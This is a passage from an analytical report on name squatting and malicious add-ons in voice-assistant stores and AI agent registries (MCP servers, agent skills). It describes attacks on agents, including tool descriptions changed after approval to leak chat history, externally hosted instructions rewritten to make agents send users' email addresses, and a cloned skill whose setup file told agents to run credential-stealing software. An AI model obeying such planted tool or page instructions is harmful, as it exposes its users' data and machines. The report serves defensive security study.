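*SkillDetective* (Young, Liao and colleagues, 2022) tested skills that were already in the stores instead of submitting new ones. Its program typed messages into the simulators that Amazon and Google provide for developers. When a skill asked a question, the program identified the type of question, gave a plausible answer and later went back to try the other answers. It then checked the skill's text, sound and images against 52 policies.

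The program flagged possible violations in 6,079 of the 54,055 Alexa skills it tested (11.2%) and 175 of the 5,583 Google skills (3.1%), which fits the earlier finding that Google's review was stricter.

Not all of these violations were serious. Young and colleagues flagged 80% of Alexa's health skills, for example, but Amazon required health skills to state in their description that they were no substitute for professional medical advice, and a harmless skill could easily lack that sentence. A store's contents also can't show how many bad skills reviewers rejected, or which skills changed only after approval.

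*SkillScanner* (2023) analysed source code and found 1,328 violations in 786 skills. Developers introduced 32% of them by copying code. Some of that code apparently came from Amazon, since 42 examples from what seemed to be official Alexa accounts broke Amazon's policies, and developers who reused them spread 81 violations to other skills. Much of what a review has to catch is therefore carelessness, and an honest developer who copied a bad example will probably fix it when told.

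In *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 developers and analysed 27 of the interviews. The developers generally agreed that ordinary skills passed review without trouble, but they found the process arbitrary. One complained that Amazon had rejected an updated skill over a feature that had been in the skill for two years and had passed review about 20 times. Another published a skill in several countries at once and found that the French and Mexican reviewers objected to different things.

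Most of the professional Alexa developers could ask contacts inside Amazon to speed up certification or give them access to extra features. Hobbyists seldom had such contacts, which people usually made at conferences. The interviews can't establish how common any of these problems were, but they are consistent with the contradictory feedback that Cheng and colleagues received, and these developers were trying to pass certification.

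Professional developers also believed that Amazon examined popular skills more strictly. One suspected that a new skill from an unknown account went live after a couple of automated checks. If so, a new lookalike would have received the lightest review. Checking skills in proportion to their use sensibly limits the harm from bad content, but it works poorly against squatting because a squatter relies on another skill's popularity.

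Seymour and colleagues also report that developers of high-profile skills could get auto-enabling for them. This supports Amazon's narrower account of that policy.

Having more people test each skill might help. In *Can Humans Detect Malicious Always-Listening Assistants?* (2022), individuals detected 7.5% to 75% of malicious apps, depending on the type of attack, while groups with pooled findings were highly successful. The study covered assistants that listen all the time, so the percentages may not apply to Alexa skills. Still, the results suggest that a store takes a considerable risk by relying on one tester.

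### What agent registries check

The official MCP registry mainly checks that publishers control their namespaces. According to Vaquill AI, a company with a server in the registry, a JavaScript package must also contain the server's registered name, so that the package and the listing point to each other. This should stop publishers from presenting a stranger's package as their own. The registry also restricts the length and format of the text in an entry, according to Model Context Protocol.

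None of these checks tests what a server does. Socket, a software security company, quotes Antanavicius, a registry developer, as saying that the project was putting off source-code scanning until after its first version. It was also putting off measures against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains harmful instructions for the model.

The MCP Registry deals with impersonation after publication, and only if someone notices it. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* says that anyone in the community can report servers that impersonate legitimate services, and that the maintainers can then remove them, though the moderation policy doesn't list impersonation as a separate ground for removal.

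The moderation policy also treats a server as spam if its description is full of marketing copy and its code does something unrelated. This rule wouldn't cover a tool that has a promotional description but works as described. Such a tool can still draw calls away from a competitor, as the experiments with promotional descriptions showed.

Anthropic automatically scans each connector submitted to its Claude directory for policy violations and by default lists it with the label "Community". Connectors that seem especially useful may get a slower review, in which people test every tool, and can then be labeled "Verified".

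Anthropic requires a tool's description to say precisely what the tool does and to match its behaviour. It rejects descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools or promote products and services. If reviewers and scanners applied these rules reliably, they would exclude many of the descriptions that attracted calls in the experiments. The rules are harder to enforce than to write, because a description can favour its own tool without containing an obvious advertisement.

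Under another rule, a server must call its provider's own service or one that it legitimately passes requests to, and its domain should match that service. But Anthropic doesn't require the proof of domain ownership that the official MCP registry does. Publishers must supply a login for a populated test account, which shows that they have access to the service but not that they own it. Anthropic does examine the tools, which the MCP registry doesn't test.

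Even the Verified label "isn't a security audit", in Anthropic's words, and the developer still operates the connector. Claude can suggest any listed connectors that seem relevant in a conversation, including those with the Community label.

Stacklok, which runs a curated registry called ToolHive, combines automated checks with manual review. It considers a project's popularity and number of maintainers, and accepts only servers with certain open-source licences. The licence requirement means reviewers can read the code, but it excludes providers who keep their code private, including many companies whose official servers users may want.

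ClawHub runs automated security scans and relies on users to report what the scans miss. Users can report a listing for reasons that include impersonation, misleading metadata and names registered in bad faith, so ClawHub's rules address squatting more directly than the MCP registry's moderation policy does. ClawHub can put a listing or its publisher on hold over severe problems, but users usually report a lookalike after it is available.

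### OX Security's two tests

The closest agent counterpart to the experiment by Cheng and colleagues is *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* by OX Security, a company that sells security products. In its test, nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves the outcome at one marketplace unexplained. The result suggests that most of these marketplaces had no effective barrier at the time. One rejection doesn't establish a failure rate for GitHub or show how its registry would treat a less obvious case.

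OX later surveyed 15,465 servers listed in five public registries. Its head of security research described the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article that also advertises the full report and a webinar. The servers led to 5,095 different hostnames, the internet addresses where servers run, and OX checked where each one pointed.

It found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, used services that let people run a public server from a personal computer. A further 2.3%, or about 117, no longer led anywhere, and six of those were on expired domains that anyone could register.

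These figures describe hosting and don't show that any server was harmful. A server in Germany or Japan counts as foreign, though a company there might well prefer it. Dead addresses are better evidence of neglect, because registries can detect them automatically but evidently left these in place. The six expired domains are the most serious finding, because whoever registered one would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

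The Hacker News article also says that OX found "no guardrails and no review" in the marketplaces. The hostname survey can't establish that, and the claim is too strong as a general description. GitHub's registry blocked a malicious server in OX's own earlier test, and Anthropic scans every submission to its directory. The description fits the more open marketplaces better.

### What a reviewer or scanner can read

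An agent skill is much easier to inspect than a voice skill. Its instructions are text, and any scripts come in the same package, so a reviewer can read what the agent will read. The same is true of an MCP server that users download and run themselves, if the package contains readable code.

A reviewer can see a remote MCP server's tool definitions and call its tools but, as with a voice skill's back end, can't inspect the running code, which stays on the provider's machine. Even if there is a public code repository, OX points out that the server can run something different.

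Scanners can inspect agent skills because their files are open to read. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-verifier* (2026) reports an automated audit of a skill with that name on the hub skills.sh. The audit found that the skill downloads packages, gives the user commands to run and asks for an API key, a password that programs use. It classed all of this as acceptable and rated the skill "safe".

All three findings concern what the skill does. A user who sees the name "claude-verifier" may also wonder whether it comes from Anthropic, which the verdict doesn't cover. A scanner could correctly pass a harmless skill that has taken another provider's name.

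The verdict also comes without an error rate. To estimate one, an independent tester would have to run the scanner on skills already known to be harmful or harmless, then count the harmful ones it missed and the harmless ones it flagged. Cheng and colleagues used a program to look for violations in 755 Alexa children's skills. They checked the 33 skills it flagged and found two false alarms, but they couldn't say how many violations it had missed. Missed violations matter more than false alarms to someone deciding whether to install a skill.

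### Failures that recur with agents

Anthropic's directory has a counterpart to Amazon's compliance form. Connector authors must label tools as read-only or destructive, and Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time. A tool wrongly labeled read-only could therefore run without the user's confirmation. Human testers might notice the mistake in a Verified connector, but only the automatic scan could catch it in a Community connector.

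Testing is also limited for Verified connectors. Reviewers check that each tool works when called correctly, which helps find broken tools. But a lookalike that works properly would pass too, just as the sleep-sound skills passed Amazon's test.

The official MCP registry's admission checks are automatic and don't judge the tool, so it doesn't have the problem of reviewers contradicting each other. It currently can't compare a new tool's description with existing ones, because its entries don't contain tool definitions. It could compare server names, but then, like Google, it would have difficulty deciding which provider should have the name.

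## Changes made after approval

Amazon reviewed a voice skill once, but the skill could keep answering requests for years. Even a perfect review stays valid only for the parts the provider can't change afterwards. For voice skills, those were the name and the list of things the skill could understand, and for some agent tools even less is fixed.

### What Amazon's approval covered

Amazon held a voice skill's configuration, which included the invocation name and the interaction model (the intents and sample utterances). The code that decided the skill's replies ran on a server the provider controlled. According to Lentzsch and colleagues, a provider who changed the configuration had to repeat the whole certification, but a change to the code triggered no new review.

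Before approval, Amazon tested the server by sending requests from several places, some without Amazon's signature, to make sure the server rejected the unsigned ones. This kept strangers from sending requests to the server, but it didn't control the server's replies.

A squatter therefore couldn't get a harmless name approved and then change it to a popular skill's name without another review. But once a lookalike name had passed, as "Phitbit" did, the skill's developer could change its replies at any time.

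Lentzsch and colleagues showed that a developer can change a skill after approval. After Amazon had certified and published their trip-planning skill, they changed the code so that it also asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to send the itinerary by text message. Amazon didn't review the change, even though the code ran on Amazon's own cloud service.

The researchers collected no user data, so the demonstration doesn't show how many people would have given their number. It also makes waiting until after approval seem more necessary than it was. In a separate test, the same researchers submitted a skill that asked for phone numbers from the start, without using Amazon's permission system, and Amazon didn't flag that either. With reviews this lax, changing the skill after approval was just a precaution. Such changes would matter much more under strict review, because better testing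 before publication can't catch a question that the skill doesn't yet ask.

Lentzsch and colleagues suggested that Amazon recheck skills at random times. They didn't expect this to solve the problem, since honest providers often update their code too. A recheck would also have to reach the changed part of the conversation, which a short test could easily miss.

### When a remote server changes its behaviour

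A remote MCP server is the closest parallel to a voice skill's server. Its provider can change the code without changing the tool's name, description or input schema. According to *ETDI* by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, the basic reason changes made after approval work is that nothing notifies the client or the user.

Under current MCP rules, neither the client nor the user would notice if a tool's code changed after approval. The example call in Model Context Protocol's (2026) preview of the July 2026 revision contains the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the client. It doesn't identify the version of the code that the user approved, and the client couldn't verify a version label anyway, because it never sees the code. A strange result might make a user suspicious, but the user would have no such hint if the tool still did its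 job.

A tool can become harmful after approval even if its provider is honest. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes cases in which someone compromises a software library that the server depends on. An honest provider might not know about this until a customer complained. The catalogue also lists gradual drift, a series of small changes that each look harmless.

The unchanged definition limits the damage somewhat, because the tool normally receives only the arguments in its input schema. To get more information, the server has to change the schema, which the client can see, or request the information in its reply, as the trip planner did. But the provider of an email tool could start keeping copies of messages without changing anything visible.

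It may also be difficult to find out later what data a tool received after it changed. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls. Some applications do anyway, but a user who learns in June that a server became malicious in March may have no record of the calls.

### When a tool's description changes

A provider can also change the definition itself. This can affect which tool the model chooses as well as what happens after the choice, since a new description may lead the model to choose the tool for requests it wouldn't have used it for before. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a case, disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a fact-of-the-day tool was modified to leak the user's chat history while still appearing to work normally.

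Here the client can detect the change, because it has to fetch a new description before that description can influence the model. It could keep the approved definition, compare it with the new one, and ask the user again if they differ, but MCP doesn't require this. Bhatt and colleagues found that clients typically store an approval under the tool's name or for the current session, so a changed description under the same name doesn't trigger a new approval request.

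An MCP server can send a message announcing that its list of tools has changed. According to Model Context Protocol, since the July 2026 revision these announcements arrive through a single stream, and clients choose which kinds they want. Every tool list must now also state how long a client may treat it as fresh, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). Both features help clients stay up to date, but neither requires the user to approve what has changed. A dishonest provider can also leave out the announcement, since it comes from the server.

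*ChainWatch* slightly overstates the problem when it says the client has no built-in way to detect changed definitions, since a client can learn of a change that the server announces. This makes little practical difference to users, however. *MCP-38* stated in March 2026 that current clients did not alert users when a definition changed, though that may not have been true of every client even then.

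Confirmation dialogs alone don't fill this gap. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven applications, including Claude's desktop program, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The testers looked for warnings, confirmation dialogs, blocked or isolated tools, and logs of suspicious activity. These can all be useful, but an "Allow this call?" dialog doesn't show the user that the tool's description has changed since last week.

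Honest providers also edit tool definitions to fix spelling mistakes and clarify descriptions. If users had to approve a tool again after every change, someone who had approved 20 harmless edits would probably approve the next one without reading it. Some proposals sign definitions or pin them to an approved version instead of relying on the user's memory.

It is unclear how often providers make harmful changes of either kind. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of public MCP servers, notes that the earlier work defining this attack included no large-scale measurement. To measure how often these changes occur, researchers would have to record the same servers' definitions repeatedly, and they would still miss changes to code they couldn't see.

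### When an agent skill refers to an outside page

An agent skill is a package of files, so its instructions stay the same as long as the user keeps the same copy. But those instructions can include reading a web page, and whoever controls the page can rewrite it. The MCP rules on tool definitions don't apply, because the agent is reading a document. The application might require the user's approval before the agent opens the page or runs a command, but it normally has no earlier version of the page for comparison.

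AIR, a security company, tested this in June 2026 with an agent skill that claimed to build web pages using a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by the hub skills.sh. The scanners examined the submitted files, which contained nothing malicious. But agents using the skill would also read a page on a website that AIR controlled, which AIR changed after people had installed the skill. The new version only made agents send their user's email address to AIR.

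AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that AIR could have taken full control of all of them. No one has independently confirmed either claim, and the company was launching its own managed marketplace for agent skills at the time.

The skill's public listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), showed about 27,500 installations. This makes AIR's figure more believable, but AIR counted agents that had followed the changed page, whereas an installation counts even if nobody ever uses the skill. For the numbers to be this close, nearly every installation must have led to a report, unless many people installed the skill by a route that the counter missed.

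In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the public traces in September: the request to add the skill to a popular collection on GitHub, the review that followed, and the file itself, which was still online three months after AIR published its report. The file contained no malicious code, which supports AIR's explanation of why the scanners passed it. These traces can't confirm how many agents followed the changed page.

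Hoppe also points out that the outside address contained the name of Google's tool but belonged to AIR. The test therefore involved squatting on a web address as well as a change after approval. A careful reader could have noticed the wrong address before AIR changed anything, but only if they knew where Google's real tool was.

Sources other than AIR have also described the general weakness. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that agent skills which fetch outside pages are risky, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found two skills on ClawHub that sent agents to an outside page with harmful instructions.

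References to outside material are common, too. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that drew instructions from unverified sources. Most of those sources may be good documentation. AIR's count covers add-ons that could change in this way, whether or not they have.

### Placeholder addresses that came to serve scams

An outside page can also turn harmful without the agent skill's author doing anything. Programmers often put a made-up web address in an example. If that address isn't reserved for examples, a stranger can register it and put harmful content there.

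In September 2026, Manifold Security found that placeholder domains cited in 349 agent skills had begun redirecting visitors to scams. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the same domains appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub. The skills' developers presumably meant no harm, and the skill files need not have changed since a reviewer read them.

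The researchers observed the redirects on macOS. The sites were cloaked, meaning they showed the scam to some visitors and something else to others. Cloaking makes a recheck less reliable because a scanner may get the harmless version. Krebs on Security (2025) describes an example from the wider web, in which a lookalike of an FBI site showed one visitor an ordinary parking page but sent a mobile user straight to deceptive content. According to the same article, most parked domains, many of them expired, now redirect people to scams or malware.

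The Hacker News reported that, in the same month, another placeholder domain, found in more than 1,700 code repositories, was showing Windows users a page designed to trick them into running a harmful command.

These counts measure citations, so they don't show how many agents or people were harmed. An agent may never visit an address in a sample line of code, and if it does, a scam page written for people may not work on it. The risk is greater when a skill tells the agent to get instructions or software from the address. AIR claims to have found 925 such skills with dead links. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR registered the addresses and took control of about 134,000 agents. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, so this figure needs at least as much caution as the 26,000.

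Checking the author doesn't help a registry with the placeholder cases. The author's identity can be genuine and the package identical to the reviewed one, but the instructions can still lead to a dangerous page. The registry would have to either keep checking the addresses or refuse skills that depend on outside pages, and refusing them would exclude many useful skills.

### How a lookalike benefits

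Any dishonest provider can benefit from changing a tool after review, but a squatter has a particular reason to wait. A lookalike that misbehaves at once risks rejection, bad reviews and a complaint from the provider it imitates. If it works properly at first, it can pass review and be installed by people who wanted the original, many of whom will have no reason to check it again.

The lookalike also gathers downloads and ratings during the waiting period, so a user comparing two similar tools may take the older and busier one for the original. *MCPGuard* describes the same pattern for MCP services, where a provider first offers good documentation and working functions so that other people build on them. Zenity Labs found attackers cloning agent skills and adding malicious code later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

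Enforcement is also harder when a tool behaves well at first, because a registry that removes tools only for proven harm has no grounds to act until the tool has changed. This is a good argument for a rule against confusing names, which can apply from the first day, whatever the tool does.

### How closely voice skills and agent tools match

Voice skills and agent tools are almost identical when their code runs on a remote server. In both, the provider can change what the software does under an approved name, and the user has no reliable way to tell. The trip planner would work much the same way if it were an MCP server.

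Voice skills and agent tools differ in what happens when the visible part changes. An MCP tool's definition is the closest equivalent to a voice skill's interaction model, since each describes what the software can be asked to do. Amazon required a new certification when the interaction model changed. The official MCP registry holds no approved version of a definition, and a server can send a new one directly to every connected client. Agent tools are therefore easier to change without review than voice skills were, although a client can compare the new definition with the old one, which an Echo owner could not do for a skill.

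Agent skills have no close counterpart on Alexa. A fixed package protects users more than a voice skill could, provided it contains everything the agent will read. If some of the instructions are on a website, the user again relies on someone else's server, which may not even belong to the skill's author.

Amazon was also better placed to respond than an MCP registry is. Every request and reply passed through its cloud, so Amazon could have compared a skill's answers over time and stopped sending requests to one that had changed for the worse. An MCP client connects directly to the server, so clients that are already connected can keep calling a tool after the registry removes its listing.

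## How much squatting has been found in public stores

Experiments show that squatting can work, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried it on real users. Researchers have searched Alexa's store for lookalike names at least three times. One team flagged almost a quarter of all third-party voice skills, while another found 85 possible cases and no systematic abuse.

Both results can be right because the teams measured different things. A store can have thousands of similar names even if no publisher is dishonest. Two names are similar if they look or sound alike. A name creates a risk if it could capture requests meant for another provider. Showing abuse requires evidence that the publisher chose the name to capture those requests.

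### Three counts of Alexa skills

| | Kumar and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Lentzsch and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the store data | December 2017 | November 2017 | January 2020 |
| What they compared | 23,368 distinct skill names | Invocation names of 19,670 third-party skills | Invocation names in the US store, which had 58,725 skills |
| What they counted | Pairs that differ by sounds Alexa tends to confuse | Skills with a competitor whose name sounds the same or nearly the same, including identical names | Pairs of different names with almost the same phonetic code |
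| Result | 381 pairs | 4,718 skills (24%) | 338 pairs, or 85 after a check by hand |
| Evidence of abuse | Eight pairs worth a closer look, no clear evidence of intent | A few suspicious names | No systematic malicious abuse |

Kumar and colleagues measured which words Alexa's speech recognition confused, then searched the store for pairs of skill names that differed in the same way. The word "fact" produced the most pairs, because Alexa often heard it as "facts" or "fax" and many skills in the store recite facts. The researchers compared the names shown in the store, which can differ from the names users say.

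Zhang and colleagues built a scanner that converts each invocation name into a sequence of sounds and finds the cheapest way to turn one name into another. Replacing the sound α with the sound β costs

*cost*(α, β) = 1 − [*S*(α, β) + *S*(β, α)] / [*F*(α) + *F*(β)].

Here *F* is how often a sound occurs and *S* is how often one sound replaces the other, both measured across 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations of the same English word. Swapping two vowels that speakers often interchange therefore counts as a small change, while swapping a vowel and a consonant counts as a large one. The scanner also added everyday words such as "my" and "please" to each name and checked whether another skill had registered the resulting name.

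The figure of 24% covers every skill with a competitor whose name is within a phonetic distance of 1. Excluding identical names lowers the count to 2,630 skills (13%), and also requiring the names to sound exactly alike leaves 531 (2.7%). The definition therefore changes the result almost ninefold for the same store in the same month. Even the threshold of 1 was cautious as a measure of risk, because the mishearings in the researchers' laboratory tests had distances of 1.8 for synthetic voices and 3.4 for human speakers.

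The stricter counts are much closer together than the headline figures. The 381 pairs Kumar and colleagues found contain at most 762 names, or 3.3% of their list, which is not far from 2.7%. The counts of identical names are also close. At the strictest threshold, about 16% of the skills Zhang and colleagues scanned had a competitor only because another skill had exactly the same name. Two years later, Lentzsch and colleagues counted identical names separately and found 17%.

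Their 85 pairs are the lowest count, covering at most 170 names in a store that had more than doubled in size. They required the names in a pair to be very similar, then removed pairs that a person would easily tell apart, such as "github stats" and "github status". Most of these names competed for requests, whatever their publishers intended, because both names in a pair usually opened the same skill on an Echo.

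Google's store had far fewer similar names. Even at the looser threshold, Zhang and colleagues found that only four of its 1,001 skills had a similar-sounding competitor. They attributed this to the store's small size and Google's ban on identical invocation names.

### Innocent and suspicious names

Many of the similar names have ordinary explanations. Of the 85 pairs, 32 were homophones, 29 differed in spelling, 18 in punctuation and six in spacing. The spelling differences include British and American variants, such as "random colour" and "random color".

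Some developers had squatted their own skills. One registered both "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal", two spellings of a Sikh greeting, probably so that Alexa would open one of them whichever spelling it recognised. This is a sensible defence against mishearing, but a program that compares names must also check who owns each skill to distinguish it from an attack.

Pairs with different owners are harder to judge. "I. p. lookup" and "eye pee lookup" came from two developers, and both found the location of an internet address. The eight pairs that Kumar and colleagues singled out include "Cat Facts" and "Cat Fax", which also seemed to do the same thing, and "Magic Eight Ball" and "Magic Hate Ball". One developer may have copied another in some of these cases, but a pun would explain several of them equally well.

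The most suspicious name that Zhang and colleagues found is "me a dog fact". It makes little sense by itself, but it fits the request "tell me a dog fact", which would otherwise go to the popular skill "dog fact". The developer evidently wanted that request, but the same person could have owned both skills, and wanting more users doesn't imply an intent to steal their information.

Zhang and colleagues also thought that two skills, "SCUBA Diving Trivia" and "Soccer Geek", were deliberately using a popular name. Both had the invocation name "space geek", which 18 other skills about the universe also used. Carelessness could also explain this. *SkillScanner* found that Alexa developers often copied code from existing examples. A developer who forgot to change the name in a copied project would get the same result.

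The 2020 search found no systematic abuse, but Lentzsch and colleagues caution that Amazon's countermeasures may have hidden it. Both earlier teams had reported their attacks to Amazon by 2018, so the company had time to remove bad skills or block new ones before the search. A search of store pages also misses any malicious skill with an innocent description that asks for private information only once it is running.

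### Similar names in agent registries

Similar names are at least as common among agent skills. *Agent Skills* (2026) grouped the listings in a marketplace by name, ignoring capitalization and special characters, and found that 46.3% shared a name with at least one other listing. A few names appeared more than 100 times. The paper attributes the most frequent names to repeated reposting or automatic publication from shared templates.

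Copies of the same skill are common. *Context Matters* (2026) collected 296,389 agent skills from four sources, including 16,755 from ClawHub and 125,928 from skills.sh. Only 238,180 were distinct, so about a fifth were duplicates. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes two ClawHub entries, "agent-community-news" and "agent-discussion", that contain identical text for a service called bothn. The publisher may have listed it twice to attract more users.

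*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 MCP server entries from six registries. Among the npm packages, it found 408 groups whose names differed only by a prefix or suffix. In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. This is weak evidence of squatting, because independent developers who connect the same service to MCP will naturally choose similar names, such as `github-mcp` and `mcp-github`.

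Afsar looked for copied tool descriptions, which affect a model's choice of tool more than names do. The 195 servers that ran in the random sample from the official MCP registry offered 2,766 tools. Only 2.8% of the tools had a near-duplicate description, and in every case the duplicate was on the same server, so none closely matched a description by another author.

That result is evidence against widespread copying, but a random sample can easily miss rare lookalikes because it reveals a pair only if it includes both the original and the copy. If Afsar had drawn the 400 servers from a pool of 8,000, the sample would have included one server in 20 but both members of only about one pair in 400. A registry could contain dozens of copied tools and the sample would probably miss all of them.

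None of these studies measured how many lookalike tools could capture an agent's calls. A count of names would be a bad substitute, because in the experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues, an identical name by itself almost never misled a model, while a tool with an unrelated name sometimes did. Li and Gao came closer by checking descriptions, and their program found 18 servers with suspicious ones. It also found 833 servers with exploitable programming flaws, which endanger users but don't suggest that the publisher is dishonest.

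### How much is malicious

Estimates of how many agent skills are malicious range from less than 0.2% to about 20%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 skills confirmed as malicious by their behaviour among 98,380 collected, or 0.16%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's finding that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the registry.

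Most of that gap comes from dividing by different totals. If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub, it had about 4,000 skills at the time. The same 800 would be under 5% of the 16,755 skills counted for *Context Matters*, and about 1% of the roughly 62,000 that ClawHub listed later in 2026. The larger collection also covered other registries, where attackers may have been less active. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 manually confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, counting copies separately, but no evidence of malicious behaviour in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh.

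A few attackers were responsible for much of the total. One accounted for 54.1% of the activity reported in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 used the same basic trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install. Shutting out two or three groups could therefore sharply reduce a registry's rate of malicious skills.

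The best-known figure for MCP servers comes from *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. VirusTotal flagged nearly 8% of the servers as possibly built for harm. But it added that developers can publish badly flawed code without bad intentions, so the figure is a measure of risk rather than a rate of abuse.

All these figures cover malicious software in general, much of which does not imitate anyone. The 54.1% figure is the closest to a count of squatting, because that attacker used a template to impersonate one brand after another. If the percentage refers to skills, that attacker accounts for about 85 out of 98,380. Squatting can also occur without malware. The code behind the 23 official-looking plugin names on ClawHub turned out to be harmless.

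### Confirmed cases of squatting

The clearest case of name squatting is a small one, an npm package called `mcp-server-github` that was published in June 2026. Anthropic's protocol project has an official package for connecting agents to GitHub, called `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws and malicious packages, says the fake package was meant to intercept installations of the official one. The fake package sent details of the user's computer to an outsider as soon as it was installed, before any model could call it.

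ClawHub had an earlier case in February 2026, when a malicious skill named "clawhub" posed as the registry's own command-line tool, according to *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* by the security company Snyk. ClawHub removed the skill after a day, but a variant with a slightly different name had nearly 100 installations when Snyk wrote about it.

The largest case involved Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On July 2, 2026, someone using the GitHub account `karli-paperclip` set up an organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the tool's entire source code. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the copied agent skills appeared on skills.sh on July 5 and were harmless at first. Six days later, the attacker added a setup document that told agents to download and run a program for stealing credentials. By August 2, the counters for the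 whole family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs.

The 1.7 million total counts installs, not victims, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected. Several of the skills had counters near 300,000, and six of those would make up the whole total, so many users may have installed the skills as a bundle and been counted about six times. The total also includes installs from before July 11. An agent had a reason to open the harmful document only when it needed to set up Paperclip.

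Whoever chose the lookalike, normally a person, first mistook it for the real skill. The agent then mistook the planted instructions for the normal way to install Paperclip. In Zenity Labs' tests, the attack reached the point of collecting credentials. But the model was not choosing between the real and fake skills.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main store for Python code. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the agent skills spent three weeks among the most popular on skills.sh. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting the skills.

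TechRadar also reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of package names that someone had reserved but left empty. TechRadar describes the empty names as stock for future attacks. That seems likely for at least some of them, but companies also create empty packages when they reserve their own names in advance.

In another case, the AI security company Straiker found a malicious copy of an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The copy was listed alongside genuine entries on MCP Market, a registry, and a network of fake GitHub accounts supported it. Someone searching the registry would have had little reason to doubt it.

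### Malicious tools that only borrowed a brand

Some widely reported cases aren't squatting in the strict sense. In June 2026, Unit 42 described five malicious skills, none of which copied another skill's name. ClawHub hadn't blocked them, although it had added automatic scanning after the first attacks.

Two of the five claimed to be assistants for TradingView, a site where traders study price charts, and led Mac users to malware that steals information. A person had to choose one of these assistants, and then the person or the agent had to follow its false installation steps. A third, which advertised connections to services such as Reddit and Spotify, delivered similar malware. The other two made money through the agent itself. One put its publisher's affiliate links into the agent's financial advice, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that favoured its operator.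 Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many people lost money or data.

On November 26, 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers that supposedly let agents check a user's reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) explains that the malware started as soon as the agent launched the server. The model didn't have to call a tool, so a confirmation prompt before each call offered no protection. The attack deceived only the person who found the project on GitHub and added it to the agent.

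The attackers had made that mistake easy. Their projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro tried, and 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had engaged with the projects looked batch-created. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallets received about $49,900 from February onwards. This total is better evidence of harm than a download count, but it leaves out the value of the stolen passwords. It also covers 36 projects, most of them trading bots and wallet tools, so it doesn't show how much money came from the two MCP servers.

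### Whether a model has chosen a squatted tool

None of these cases shows a model choosing a squatted tool for a real user when the genuine tool was also available. Anbiaee and colleagues produced that outcome in the laboratory. In the public cases, the problem arose before the model chose a tool, when someone installed the wrong thing, or after, when an agent obeyed instructions from a tool it already had.

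The nearest example is in *AgentBaiting* (2026), an investigation by Island, which makes a browser for companies. It covered about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects from a single operation, more than 800 of which posed as agent skills or MCP servers. Public registries contained over 600 listings for these, though Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had collected them automatically.

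Island then asked three AI products to find tools without giving them links. When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini put a malicious project first, and ChatGPT called the same project the best place to start. When asked for a skill that writes cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a harmless one but also listed a malicious alternative and repeated its installation steps. In other runs, Claude Code detected the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the project.

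These models were misled about which software to trust, but this happened while they were searching for something to install. Researchers wrote the prompts, and a person would still have had to follow the models' advice. Island reports the results as examples and gives no success rate. If an agent had permission to install what it found, the same mistake would be enough to infect the computer without a person acting on the advice.

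Island also measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 projects across the whole operation. Most projects in the operation stored their malware in a way that GitHub doesn't count, so the figure is not a total. It is also not an estimate for the fake agent tools, because it covers other kinds of projects, and the most downloaded ones that Island names are an HTML parser, a résumé parser and an image generator.

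The lack of a reported run-time case doesn't prove that none has occurred. Security companies know how to find the files and network traffic that malware leaves, but a squatted email tool that sends the message correctly leaves almost nothing to notice. On the other hand, an attacker whose code is already running on the user's computer has little need to compete for calls, which alone could explain why nobody has reported a case.

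### Why abuse appeared with agents

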